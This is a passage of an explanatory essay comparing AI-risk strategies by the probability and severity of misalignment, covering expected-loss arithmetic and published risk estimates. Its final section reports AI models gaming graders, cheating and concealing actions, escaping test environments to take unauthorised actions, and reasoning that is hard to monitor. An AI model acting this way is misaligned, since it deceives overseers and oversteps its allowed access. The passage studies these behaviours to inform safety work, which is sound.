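# Comparing strategies for AI risk by the probability and severity of misalignment

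## What is being compared

An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behavior conflict with what its developers intended. Some researchers think that misalignment in very capable systems could cause humanity to lose control of its future or go extinct. Others find that implausible. Researchers also disagree about what to do, and their proposals range from racing ahead to stopping AI development altogether. Comparing these proposals requires estimates of how probable each bad outcome is under each strategy and how severe it would be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes loss of control as a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity.

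The question has become more urgent during 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. METR measures a task's length by how long people need to complete it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and the update finds some capabilities still growing exponentially. The models' judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, without a deliberate slowdown,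 some time in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace all its human ones.

Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that AI progress at the developer Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

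### Misalignment, misuse and accident

Only some of the harms AI can cause involve misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user does, as when a hacker gets a system to help attack critical infrastructure against the developer's wishes. In an accident, which the paper calls a "mistake", nobody does. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving answers that pass human checking even though it has information that they are wrong.

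Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. They apply it to a bias that training has instilled like an instinct, and to harm that the system doesn't try to hide, so misalignment in their sense requires neither malice nor deception.

Misalignment has two standard explanations. Developers may train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Alternatively, the system may generalise wrongly from a training signal that is fine. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

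The categories overlap. A misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues also treat structural risks as a separate category, where many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly and no change to any one of them would have prevented the harm.

The distinctions matter for comparing strategies because a measure against one danger can leave another unaffected or make it worse. For example, keeping the best models inside a single government project keeps them away from terrorists, but it does not by itself make the models do what the project intends, and it may provoke a rival state.

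### The outcomes

The possible results of misalignment run from the trivial to the final. Five headings are enough for most purposes.

A contained failure is one that people notice and correct before it does wide damage. Such failures already happen. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them. Nobody had intended this, and it had few consequences.

A large disaster kills many people or wrecks systems that societies depend on, but humanity stays in charge and can recover. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could be worth. No particular death toll separates the two. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if the survivors of one keep the knowledge and organisation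 to rebuild and the survivors of the other lose them permanently. They class this permanent loss, which they call irreversible collapse, with the existential outcomes even though people are still alive.

Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses control of its future for good, whether or not people survive. It can happen without any dramatic event if governments and firms hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody has a realistic way to take the decisions back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could also make humans lose control without any system gaining it. Much of this gradual disempowerment would count as structural risk in Shah and colleagues' scheme. A comparison confined to misalignment therefore has to state how much of it is included, because two authors with the same expectations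 will report different totals if they include different amounts.

In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain effectively all power over the world, against human wishes. Some or all people may survive, and their lives might be comfortable or wretched, so "takeover with survivors" covers a wide range of severity.

Extinction means that no human is left alive. A claim that AI would cause extinction needs more explanation than claims about the other outcomes, because people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Evidence that AI could devastate global institutions does not by itself show that it would kill everyone.

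These headings overlap, and events need not pass through them in order. For example, a takeover that leaves survivors is also a permanent disempowerment if nobody can reverse it. For the arithmetic below, each possible future has to appear exactly once, so it goes under the last heading that fits. "Permanent disempowerment" therefore means only the cases with neither a takeover nor extinction. Irreversible collapse needs its own heading or has to be grouped with another permanent outcome of similar severity.

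P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Two people's figures are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome by the same date. One person may mean extinction this century, while another means any permanent loss of control.

### The strategies

Racing with ordinary safeguards is the strategy closest to current practice. Companies build more capable systems as fast as competition pushes them, and test and monitor those systems as far as that pace allows. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this scenario "Light-Touch" and doubt that it can last, because governments are likely to step in once AI matters enough to their militaries and economies.

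Another strategy is to get ahead and then use the lead to work on safety. A developer's lead time is the number of months or years it is ahead of its rivals, which it can use to go slower. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, distinguishes a company that uses a lead of two to nine months from an effort in which the US government secures one to three years. A state can also race without intending to use its lead for safety. The US National Project that Barnett and Scher describe aims at unilateral control over AI development worldwide, whether or not its managers would ever use the lead to be cautious.

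An international slowdown is a verified agreement between states to slow AI development without stopping it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one in detail. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at every strategically relevant activity) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also forces AI labs to be more transparent and spreads power across more companies and countries.

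A shutdown goes further and stops frontier development altogether until it is judged safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty that would prohibit research leading towards superintelligence and verify compliance by several means. How long a shutdown would last is uncertain, and a two-year shutdown is a different strategy from a forty-year one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it is unclear which conditions should decide when such limits are relaxed, and Barnett and Scher think that reaching justified confidence could take decades.

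Building resilience means making society better able to withstand AI failures and recover from them. Shah and colleagues give the example of using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. A government can add resilience to any of the other strategies, whereas it has to choose between racing and a shutdown.

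States might also slow one another down without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage any rival project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher treat this as a separate scenario and doubt that it would be stable.

### Expected loss

Probability and severity combine in one formula. For a strategy *s* and the possible outcomes *o*:

Expected loss of *s* = the sum over all *o* of P(*o* given *s*) × severity(*o*)

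P(*o* given *s*) is the probability of the outcome if the strategy is carried out. Severity is how much is lost if the outcome occurs, measured on a stated scale such as deaths or the share of the future's value. The outcomes must not overlap and must cover every case, so that the probabilities under each strategy add to 100%.

Suppose that under strategy X, many developers run modest systems that fail fairly often, but usually in ways people can repair. Under strategy Y, a single project runs a very powerful, heavily protected system that seldom fails, but people can rarely repair the damage when it does. All the numbers are invented, and the table omits irreversible collapse for brevity.

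| Outcome | Severity (share of the future's value lost) | Chance under X | Chance under Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained failure, or none | 0% | 75% | 88% |
| Large disaster | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Permanent disempowerment without takeover | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Takeover with survivors | 80% | 2% | 3% |
| Extinction | 100% | 1% | 4% |

Y has a higher expected loss than X, even though a catastrophe, meaning anything from a large disaster upwards, is about half as likely under Y (12%) as under X (25%). The expected loss for X is 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.6 + 1.0, or 4.8% of the future's value. For Y it is 0.1 + 1.8 + 2.4 + 4.0, or 8.3%. Y's is higher because most of its catastrophes are permanent, whereas most of X's are recoverable.

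The ranking depends on the severities as much as on the probabilities. If a large disaster reduced the future's value by about 24% instead of 5%, the two strategies would tie, and above 24%, Y would be better. Someone who counted only deaths would give no weight to a disempowerment in which everyone lives. If "catastrophe" meant only the last three rows, X would also have the lower probability (5% against 10%), and the conflict would disappear.

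Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into two branches. The first is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. The second is the chance of reaching one of those outcomes without such a catastrophe. Resilience mainly lowers the chance that a catastrophe leads to one of them. For example, if a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 10% chance of leading to such an outcome, the first branch contributes 1%. If gradual disempowerment adds 2%, the total is 3%. Better recovery planning that halved the chance of a catastrophe leading to such an outcome would lower the total to 2.5%. It would not reduce the 2% from gradual disempowerment unless it also kept institutions able to take decisions back from machines.

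### Risk, feasibility and marginal effect

The formula describes what happens if a strategy is carried out. People arguing about AI policy often confuse this with whether the strategy will be carried out or whether it deserves their time, but those questions have different answers.

The risk under a strategy is the probability of catastrophe if the strategy is carried out, and its feasibility is the probability that it is carried out. Scher and colleagues separate the two in their treaty proposal. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states implemented it today, and add that the political will to do so does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project likewise calls its slowdown a recommendation, not a prediction. The objection that governments will probably never sign such agreements is about feasibility and does not affect how safe the world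 would be if they did.

Feasibility can also change. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Barnett and Scher similarly want an "off switch" so that the technical and legal means of halting exist before anyone decides to halt.

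The marginal effect is how much one more unit of effort changes the total risk. If the world will follow exactly one of several strategies, the total risk is the sum of each strategy's feasibility (the probability that the world follows it) times the risk under it. Effort can make a safer strategy more likely, which lowers the total risk by the shift in probability times the difference in risk between that strategy and the one it replaces. It can also make a given strategy safer, which lowers the total risk by the reduction in that strategy's risk times its feasibility.

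In another invented example, a slowdown has a 5% chance of happening and would carry a 10% risk. The lead-time strategy, in which a company or state spends its lead, has a 45% chance and would carry a 40% risk. Plain racing has a 50% chance and would carry a 60% risk. The total risk is 48.5%. A year of campaigning that moves one percentage point of probability from racing to the slowdown lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. A year of technical work that cuts the risk under the lead-time strategy from 40% to 38% lowers it by 0.9 points. The technical work does more good, although the slowdown is by far the safest strategy. If the campaign moved two points of probability instead, it would lower the total risk by a full point, more than the technical work does.

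Greenblatt estimates that takeover risk ranges from 7% under a plan with strong international cooperation to 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Yet he concludes that most work should go into the plans where a company has a few months' lead or where only a small internal team is trying to reduce the risk. Barnett and Scher put most of their research agenda into making a halt possible because they think the alternatives are unacceptably dangerous. The two positions therefore differ about risk, but they may also differ about how far effort can shift political will, which can't be resolved by comparing risk estimates alone.

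## Estimating the chance of catastrophe step by step

Nobody can read the chance of an AI catastrophe off past frequencies, because none has happened. Researchers often break the catastrophe into steps instead. They estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened, and then multiply. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

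The formula is exact. Errors come from the numbers people put into it, or from catastrophes that don't need all the steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so such a system with the wrong objective could have a reason to seek power and resist correction.

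| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith's credence, 2021 |
|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
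| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%.

Most of his doubt is about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain the damage. Developers select systems for measured behaviour and don't directly control or understand the objectives behind it, which makes unintended power-seeking plausible. But selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might do much to prevent it, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless the system is deceiving its testers. Damage of $1 trillion would be about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of losing everything. Large failures would bring recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back nuclear power.

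Carlsmith is unsure of these numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises.

Carlsmith's estimates for the premises on timing and incentives are now out of date. Carlsmith left a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build such systems by 2070, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027. Carlsmith doubted the premise on incentives mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful, in which case collections of specialised systems would do most of the work. But companies are already building agents that plan, and investing enormous sums in them. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged raises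 the product of all six to 9.9%.

But leaving the other four unchanged is probably a mistake. Carlsmith gave the premise on alignment difficulty only 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have far less time. But the dangerous systems will also be more like today's, so we can learn more about them from experiments on today's models.

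Other researchers who reviewed the report assigned their own probabilities to the premises, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad had the lowest total. He gave 0.1% to the premise on alignment difficulty and 0.5% to the step from great damage to permanent disempowerment. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the same two premises 75% and 95%, and his total was 65%. Agreeing on the steps evidently does little to make people agree on the total, but it does show which premises they disagree on.

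### Near-certainty and 2.6%

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think catastrophe is close to certain by default. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training an AI to behave correctly doesn't necessarily give it the right motives. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to care about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, since caring about any of these would get the barn painted. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception.

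The two authors argue that once such a system is much smarter than people, it will find better ways to satisfy its drives than doing what people want. People could interfere with its plans, and they use resources it could use, so it would get rid of them, probably with technology nobody had thought possible. Trial and error would not help much, because a method that works on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to take over, and nobody would get a second try. They also expect little from warnings. They think a disaster people can recover from would probably involve a much dumber AI, so it might not lead to measures against superintelligence.

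MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) predicts that AI will quickly outperform humans once it can do general scientific work, because it would have many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough.

A critical review of the book divides the same story into five stages and arrives at 2.6%. The reviewer gives the following chances, each assuming the ones before:

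- Somebody builds superintelligent agents: 90%.
- Ordinary training fails to prevent catastrophic misalignment: 30%.
- More sophisticated alignment methods fail too: 30%.
- No near miss leads people to shut the technology down: 40%.
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80%.

The reviewer rejects the analogy with evolution. Evolution favoured creatures that reproduced, whether or not they cared about reproducing, and it could not prepare them for environments that didn't exist yet. Developers can train for the motive itself and test it in many unfamiliar settings. The reviewer also expects something worse than Chernobyl to happen before any AI can take over, and thinks people would probably react to it.

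Someone who thought each of the five stages was 90% likely to go badly would put the chance of catastrophe at only 59%. To be nearly certain of catastrophe, a person must therefore be nearly certain that every stage will go badly, or have a reason to think that the stages are not really separate. Soares thinks they are not. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he uses a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and assigns the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%. He thinks even this is too low, and most of his remaining hope comes from the possibility that AI will take longer to arrive than he expects.

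Much of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually. Soares argues that an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't get 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replies that early planes flew a few hundred feet in 1903, and it took time before one could cross the Atlantic. If dangerous abilities develop like aviation, recoverable failures should come before unrecoverable ones, and a middling probability of containment is reasonable. If they arrive all at once, there may be no useful warning, and several of the stages fail together.

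The evolution analogy is one example of a selection process producing unintended drives. It supports taking the possibility seriously, but an estimate of 95% needs much more evidence. The reviewer's two estimates of 30% also have a weakness, because they rely on the good behaviour of current models, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect not to carry over to smarter ones.

Each of these totals averages over the different ways people might respond to AI risk, so none of them gives the risk under a particular strategy. The reviewer's 40%, for example, includes a guess about whether governments and companies would shut AI down, and Carlsmith's premise on damage includes a guess about how careful developers will be. Comparing strategies therefore requires estimating every step again for each one. A longer slowdown might make alignment failure less likely, while better defences would mainly affect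 whether the damage spreads.

### Long chains and correlated steps

Six steps at 50% each give 1.6% if they are independent. If they stand or fall together, the answer is 50%.

The formula works in both cases. In the second, the correct inputs are 50% for one step and 100% for each of the other five, because once one has happened the rest are certain. People find it hard to estimate these inputs because they have to imagine learning that the earlier steps came true and then revise their whole picture of the world, and they tend to revise too little.

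Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each step has a 20% chance of happening if they are competent and an 80% chance if they are not. The chance of all six happening is then 13%, nearly all of it from the incompetent case. A careless estimator would take the 50% chance that each step has on its own, multiply the six together, and get 1.6%. That is too low because each step that happens is evidence that institutions are incompetent, which makes the next step more likely.

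The number of steps also affects the estimate. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% for a premise cannot get a total above 53% with six steps, or above 28% with twelve, however strong the evidence is. Carlsmith compressed his argument to three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. He also defends long chains, reasonably, on the grounds that putting several conditions into one premise can hide the fact that all of them have to hold.

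Splitting survival into many required steps can also make it look unlikely. Soares has listed many things that must go right for humanity to survive. For example, a leading developer needs enough time, researchers need to notice every fatal problem before it strikes, and managers need to tell real solutions from fake ones. If six such requirements each had a 50% chance of being met and were independent, the chance of survival would be 1.6%. Soares accepts that they are not independent, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product. He remains pessimistic because he thinks they all depend on general competence, and that humanity has shown little of it, for example during the COVID-19 pandemic.

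Lifland makes a related objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith's framework assumes humanity is safe if any step in a particular chain of events fails to happen. Lifland would rather ask how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and he thinks Carlsmith's framing makes estimates of the risk too low. When many developers can build dangerous systems, avoiding one disaster doesn't prevent the next. If each year carries a 3% risk and nothing ends the danger, the risk over twenty years is 46%.

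There may also be several routes to catastrophe. With *n* independent routes, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five routes at 10% each give 41%. But some "disjunctive" arguments raise the probability of a single step instead of adding a route. MIRI's point about speed and mathematical ability makes it more likely that AI becomes able to overpower people, but the AI would still have to be misaligned.

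Other routes to catastrophe skip a step. A developer might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that multiplying the steps' probabilities therefore gives a lower bound, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points. If that is right, these routes affect the estimate much less than the disputed probabilities of the steps do.

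A low estimate reached by multiplying probabilities can also seem more modest than it is. An estimate of 5% implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a critic complains that readers anchor on the lowest number in a researcher's reasonable range. A sensible precaution is to make the estimate twice, once from a list of what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen and once from a list of what must go right to avoid it. Someone who gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from the first list and a 20% chance of safety from the second has contradictory estimates and needs to revise at least one list.

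### What happens when each step gets a distribution

People are often unsure what probability to give each step, so Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* replaces the single number for each step with a spread of answers. The answers came from 42 people on internet forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The questions broadly followed Carlsmith's steps, except that they took the invention of advanced AI as given and had no 2070 deadline.

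The model picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had earlier used the method to study why humans see no alien civilisations. The chance of catastrophe came out below 3% in just over half the runs, and at 50% or more in about 5% of them.

The results cluster at the low end because one low probability makes the whole product small. A high probability can't make up for it, since multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged. Six draws of 60% give 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% and another to 100% gives 1.3%.

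Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of *n* odds is the *n*th root of their product. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader named Ross argues that this is the wrong number to act on and gives the ordinary average of the same results as 9.65%.

Ross is right that once somebody has a distribution over possible risks, decisions should use its ordinary average. Suppose a bet has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and both are equally likely. Over many such bets, people win 25% of the time. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, they gain $5 per bet on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, and people who relied on that figure would refuse the bet. The geometric mean can still be a good way to combine several experts' forecasts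 into one.

Independent draws don't lower that average, because the average of their products equals the product of their averages. The fall to 1.6% therefore depends on the choice of summary statistic. The draws also probably shouldn't be independent. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that a misaligned system is hard to contain, but the model can combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment. Bates admits that the method fails when the steps are correlated. Keeping the pessimistic answers together would produce more very high results and raise the average.

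The model shows that a moderate average can hide many low estimates and a few very high ones. This would matter if people could find out which estimates are right before choosing a strategy. Bates found that the estimate for containment best distinguished the low-risk runs from the high-risk ones. The non-experts gave people roughly even odds of correcting a misbehaving AI, while the self-described experts gave them about a one in four chance. Good evidence about containment could therefore be very useful for choosing a strategy.

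But this spread is in people's opinions, and it doesn't follow that we probably live in a low-risk world. Ross points out that a 10% risk can equally well be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%. Splitting the risk this way is useful only if the split corresponds to something people can learn or influence.

### Takeover, death and a ruined future

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published separate probabilities for several outcomes. They are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much an estimate depends on which outcome is being estimated.

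| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% through other causes such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% extinction without takeover, 15% other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

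Any of the three probabilities could be called his p(doom). They overlap, so adding them would count the same futures more than once. If there is a takeover, he thinks it equally likely that most people die or that most survive. "Most" means more than half of humanity, so even the 20% is not quite an estimate of the chance of extinction.

Christiano warned against treating the figures as precise, saying he might give 33% one day and 66% another. He said his 15% estimate for takeover by AI systems that humans build would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, though he found it hard to say exactly what "no effort" would mean. The difference between 15% and 50% is at least as important for choosing a strategy as the headline number.

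### Routes that the chain leaves out

Carlsmith deliberately leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which misalignment does not involve seeking power. Working backwards from the outcome helps show how much this omits. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies every way AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, another institution, individuals, or the AI itself. An event that fits several categories counts only under the first.

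Carlsmith's chain mostly covers cases where the AI itself intends to kill. It can also include some where nobody does, if a system takes power for another purpose and people die as a side effect. In one of the taxonomy's other scenarios, rival states give drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation, and a border violation escalates into a world war. In another, a robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff. A perfect solution to alignment would not prevent either disaster, because the drones and the company's machines may be doing exactly what their owners want.

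The unintentional scenario is harder to classify. Robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and political offices, and eventually replace farmland with solar panels because the panels are more profitable. People starve, although nobody set out to kill them. Some of this might count as misalignment, but much of it is structural risk.

Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, so the length of their list of scenarios is not by itself a reason to think the total risk is high. Their categories are exhaustive only for killing, and leave out a takeover that people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanent disempowerment needs its own chain of steps. Gradual disempowerment need not involve $1 trillion of damage, so it could occur even if Carlsmith's fourth premise is false.

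The omitted routes to catastrophe may be more probable than the included ones. The reviewer who puts misalignment at 2.6% gives about 8% to extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI in other ways. More than half of Christiano's 46% comes from outcomes other than takeover. A researcher who responded to Christiano assigned a one-in-three chance to events fitting none of the categories.

Reducing the risk from one route can also increase the risk from another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between restricting access to powerful models, which helps against some dangers, and spreading access, which helps against concentration of power. A strategy that halves the risk in Carlsmith's chain could still raise the total risk if it makes a coup or a war between states more likely.

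## What tests and theory say about whether AI will be misaligned

The estimates above disagree widely about how hard alignment is, even though researchers now have plenty of evidence about how AI models behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. These views are compatible because good behaviour today is evidence about future systems only if a misaligned model would have behaved differently and future systems resemble current ones.

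### How much a passed test is worth

The weight of a test result depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is misaligned divided by its probability if the model is aligned. Multiplying the prior odds of misalignment by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose someone thinks a model is 30% likely to be misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a misaligned one 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are aligned and 665 of those pass, while 300 are misaligned and 30 of those pass. A pass therefore lowers the probability of misalignment to 30 out of 695, or about 4%.

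Now suppose that misaligned models often recognise the test and behave well because of it, so that 60% of them pass. Then 180 of the 845 models that pass are misaligned, and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment only from 30% to about 21%. A second test may not help. If the misaligned models that recognised the first test also recognise the second, the probability after both passes is about 22%, slightly higher because a few aligned models fail the second test by accident. Failing is still informative, because 120 of the 155 models that fail the first test are misaligned.

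### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves identically to one that learned what they intended, so an ordinary test can't distinguish the two (its likelihood ratio is 1).

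*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let them finish the job.

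The researchers did this with snapshots from the training of o3, an older OpenAI model. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

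The team also tried harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the late snapshot sided with the grader more than the early one did, while results for conflicts between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uneven on the other two. The team checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader.

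These snapshots had no safety training, so 87% is not an estimate for any released product. The result is still worrying, because Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning. Pleasing the grader earns reward in almost every training environment, and training can't penalise a model that does it well.

They also found models that noticed they were being tested. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. Another, GPT-5.5, treated a conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so we can't tell from them how often such reasoning happens. They also cite Anthropic, which monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training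 episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

It is becoming harder to catch this by reading a model's written reasoning. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the invented example, evaluators would then not know whether a misaligned model has a 10% or a 60% chance of passing, and this uncertainty matters more than the exact score.

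### Cheating and real incidents

Models also fail tests, some far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 20 models in 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

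OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Some of the most capable models cheated least, so greater capability evidently doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating. But as with any test, a model that recognised the scenarios would also score well.

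Results also depend on which test is used. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Some failures have affected real systems. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate British test, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic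 and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these evaluations, and it attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. The incidents are cases of misalignment, but nothing in them suggests a lasting desire for power. The OpenAI agents, for example, were trying to get test answers. We also can't calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing how many runs had none.

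Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. An August 2026 Anthropic study mentioned by InternetUA gives this view some experimental support, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The cheating rates should therefore move an estimate of future misalignment somewhat in both directions, since they make it more likely both that careless training produces dangerous systems and that careful training makes a difference.

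### Does alignment training carry over?

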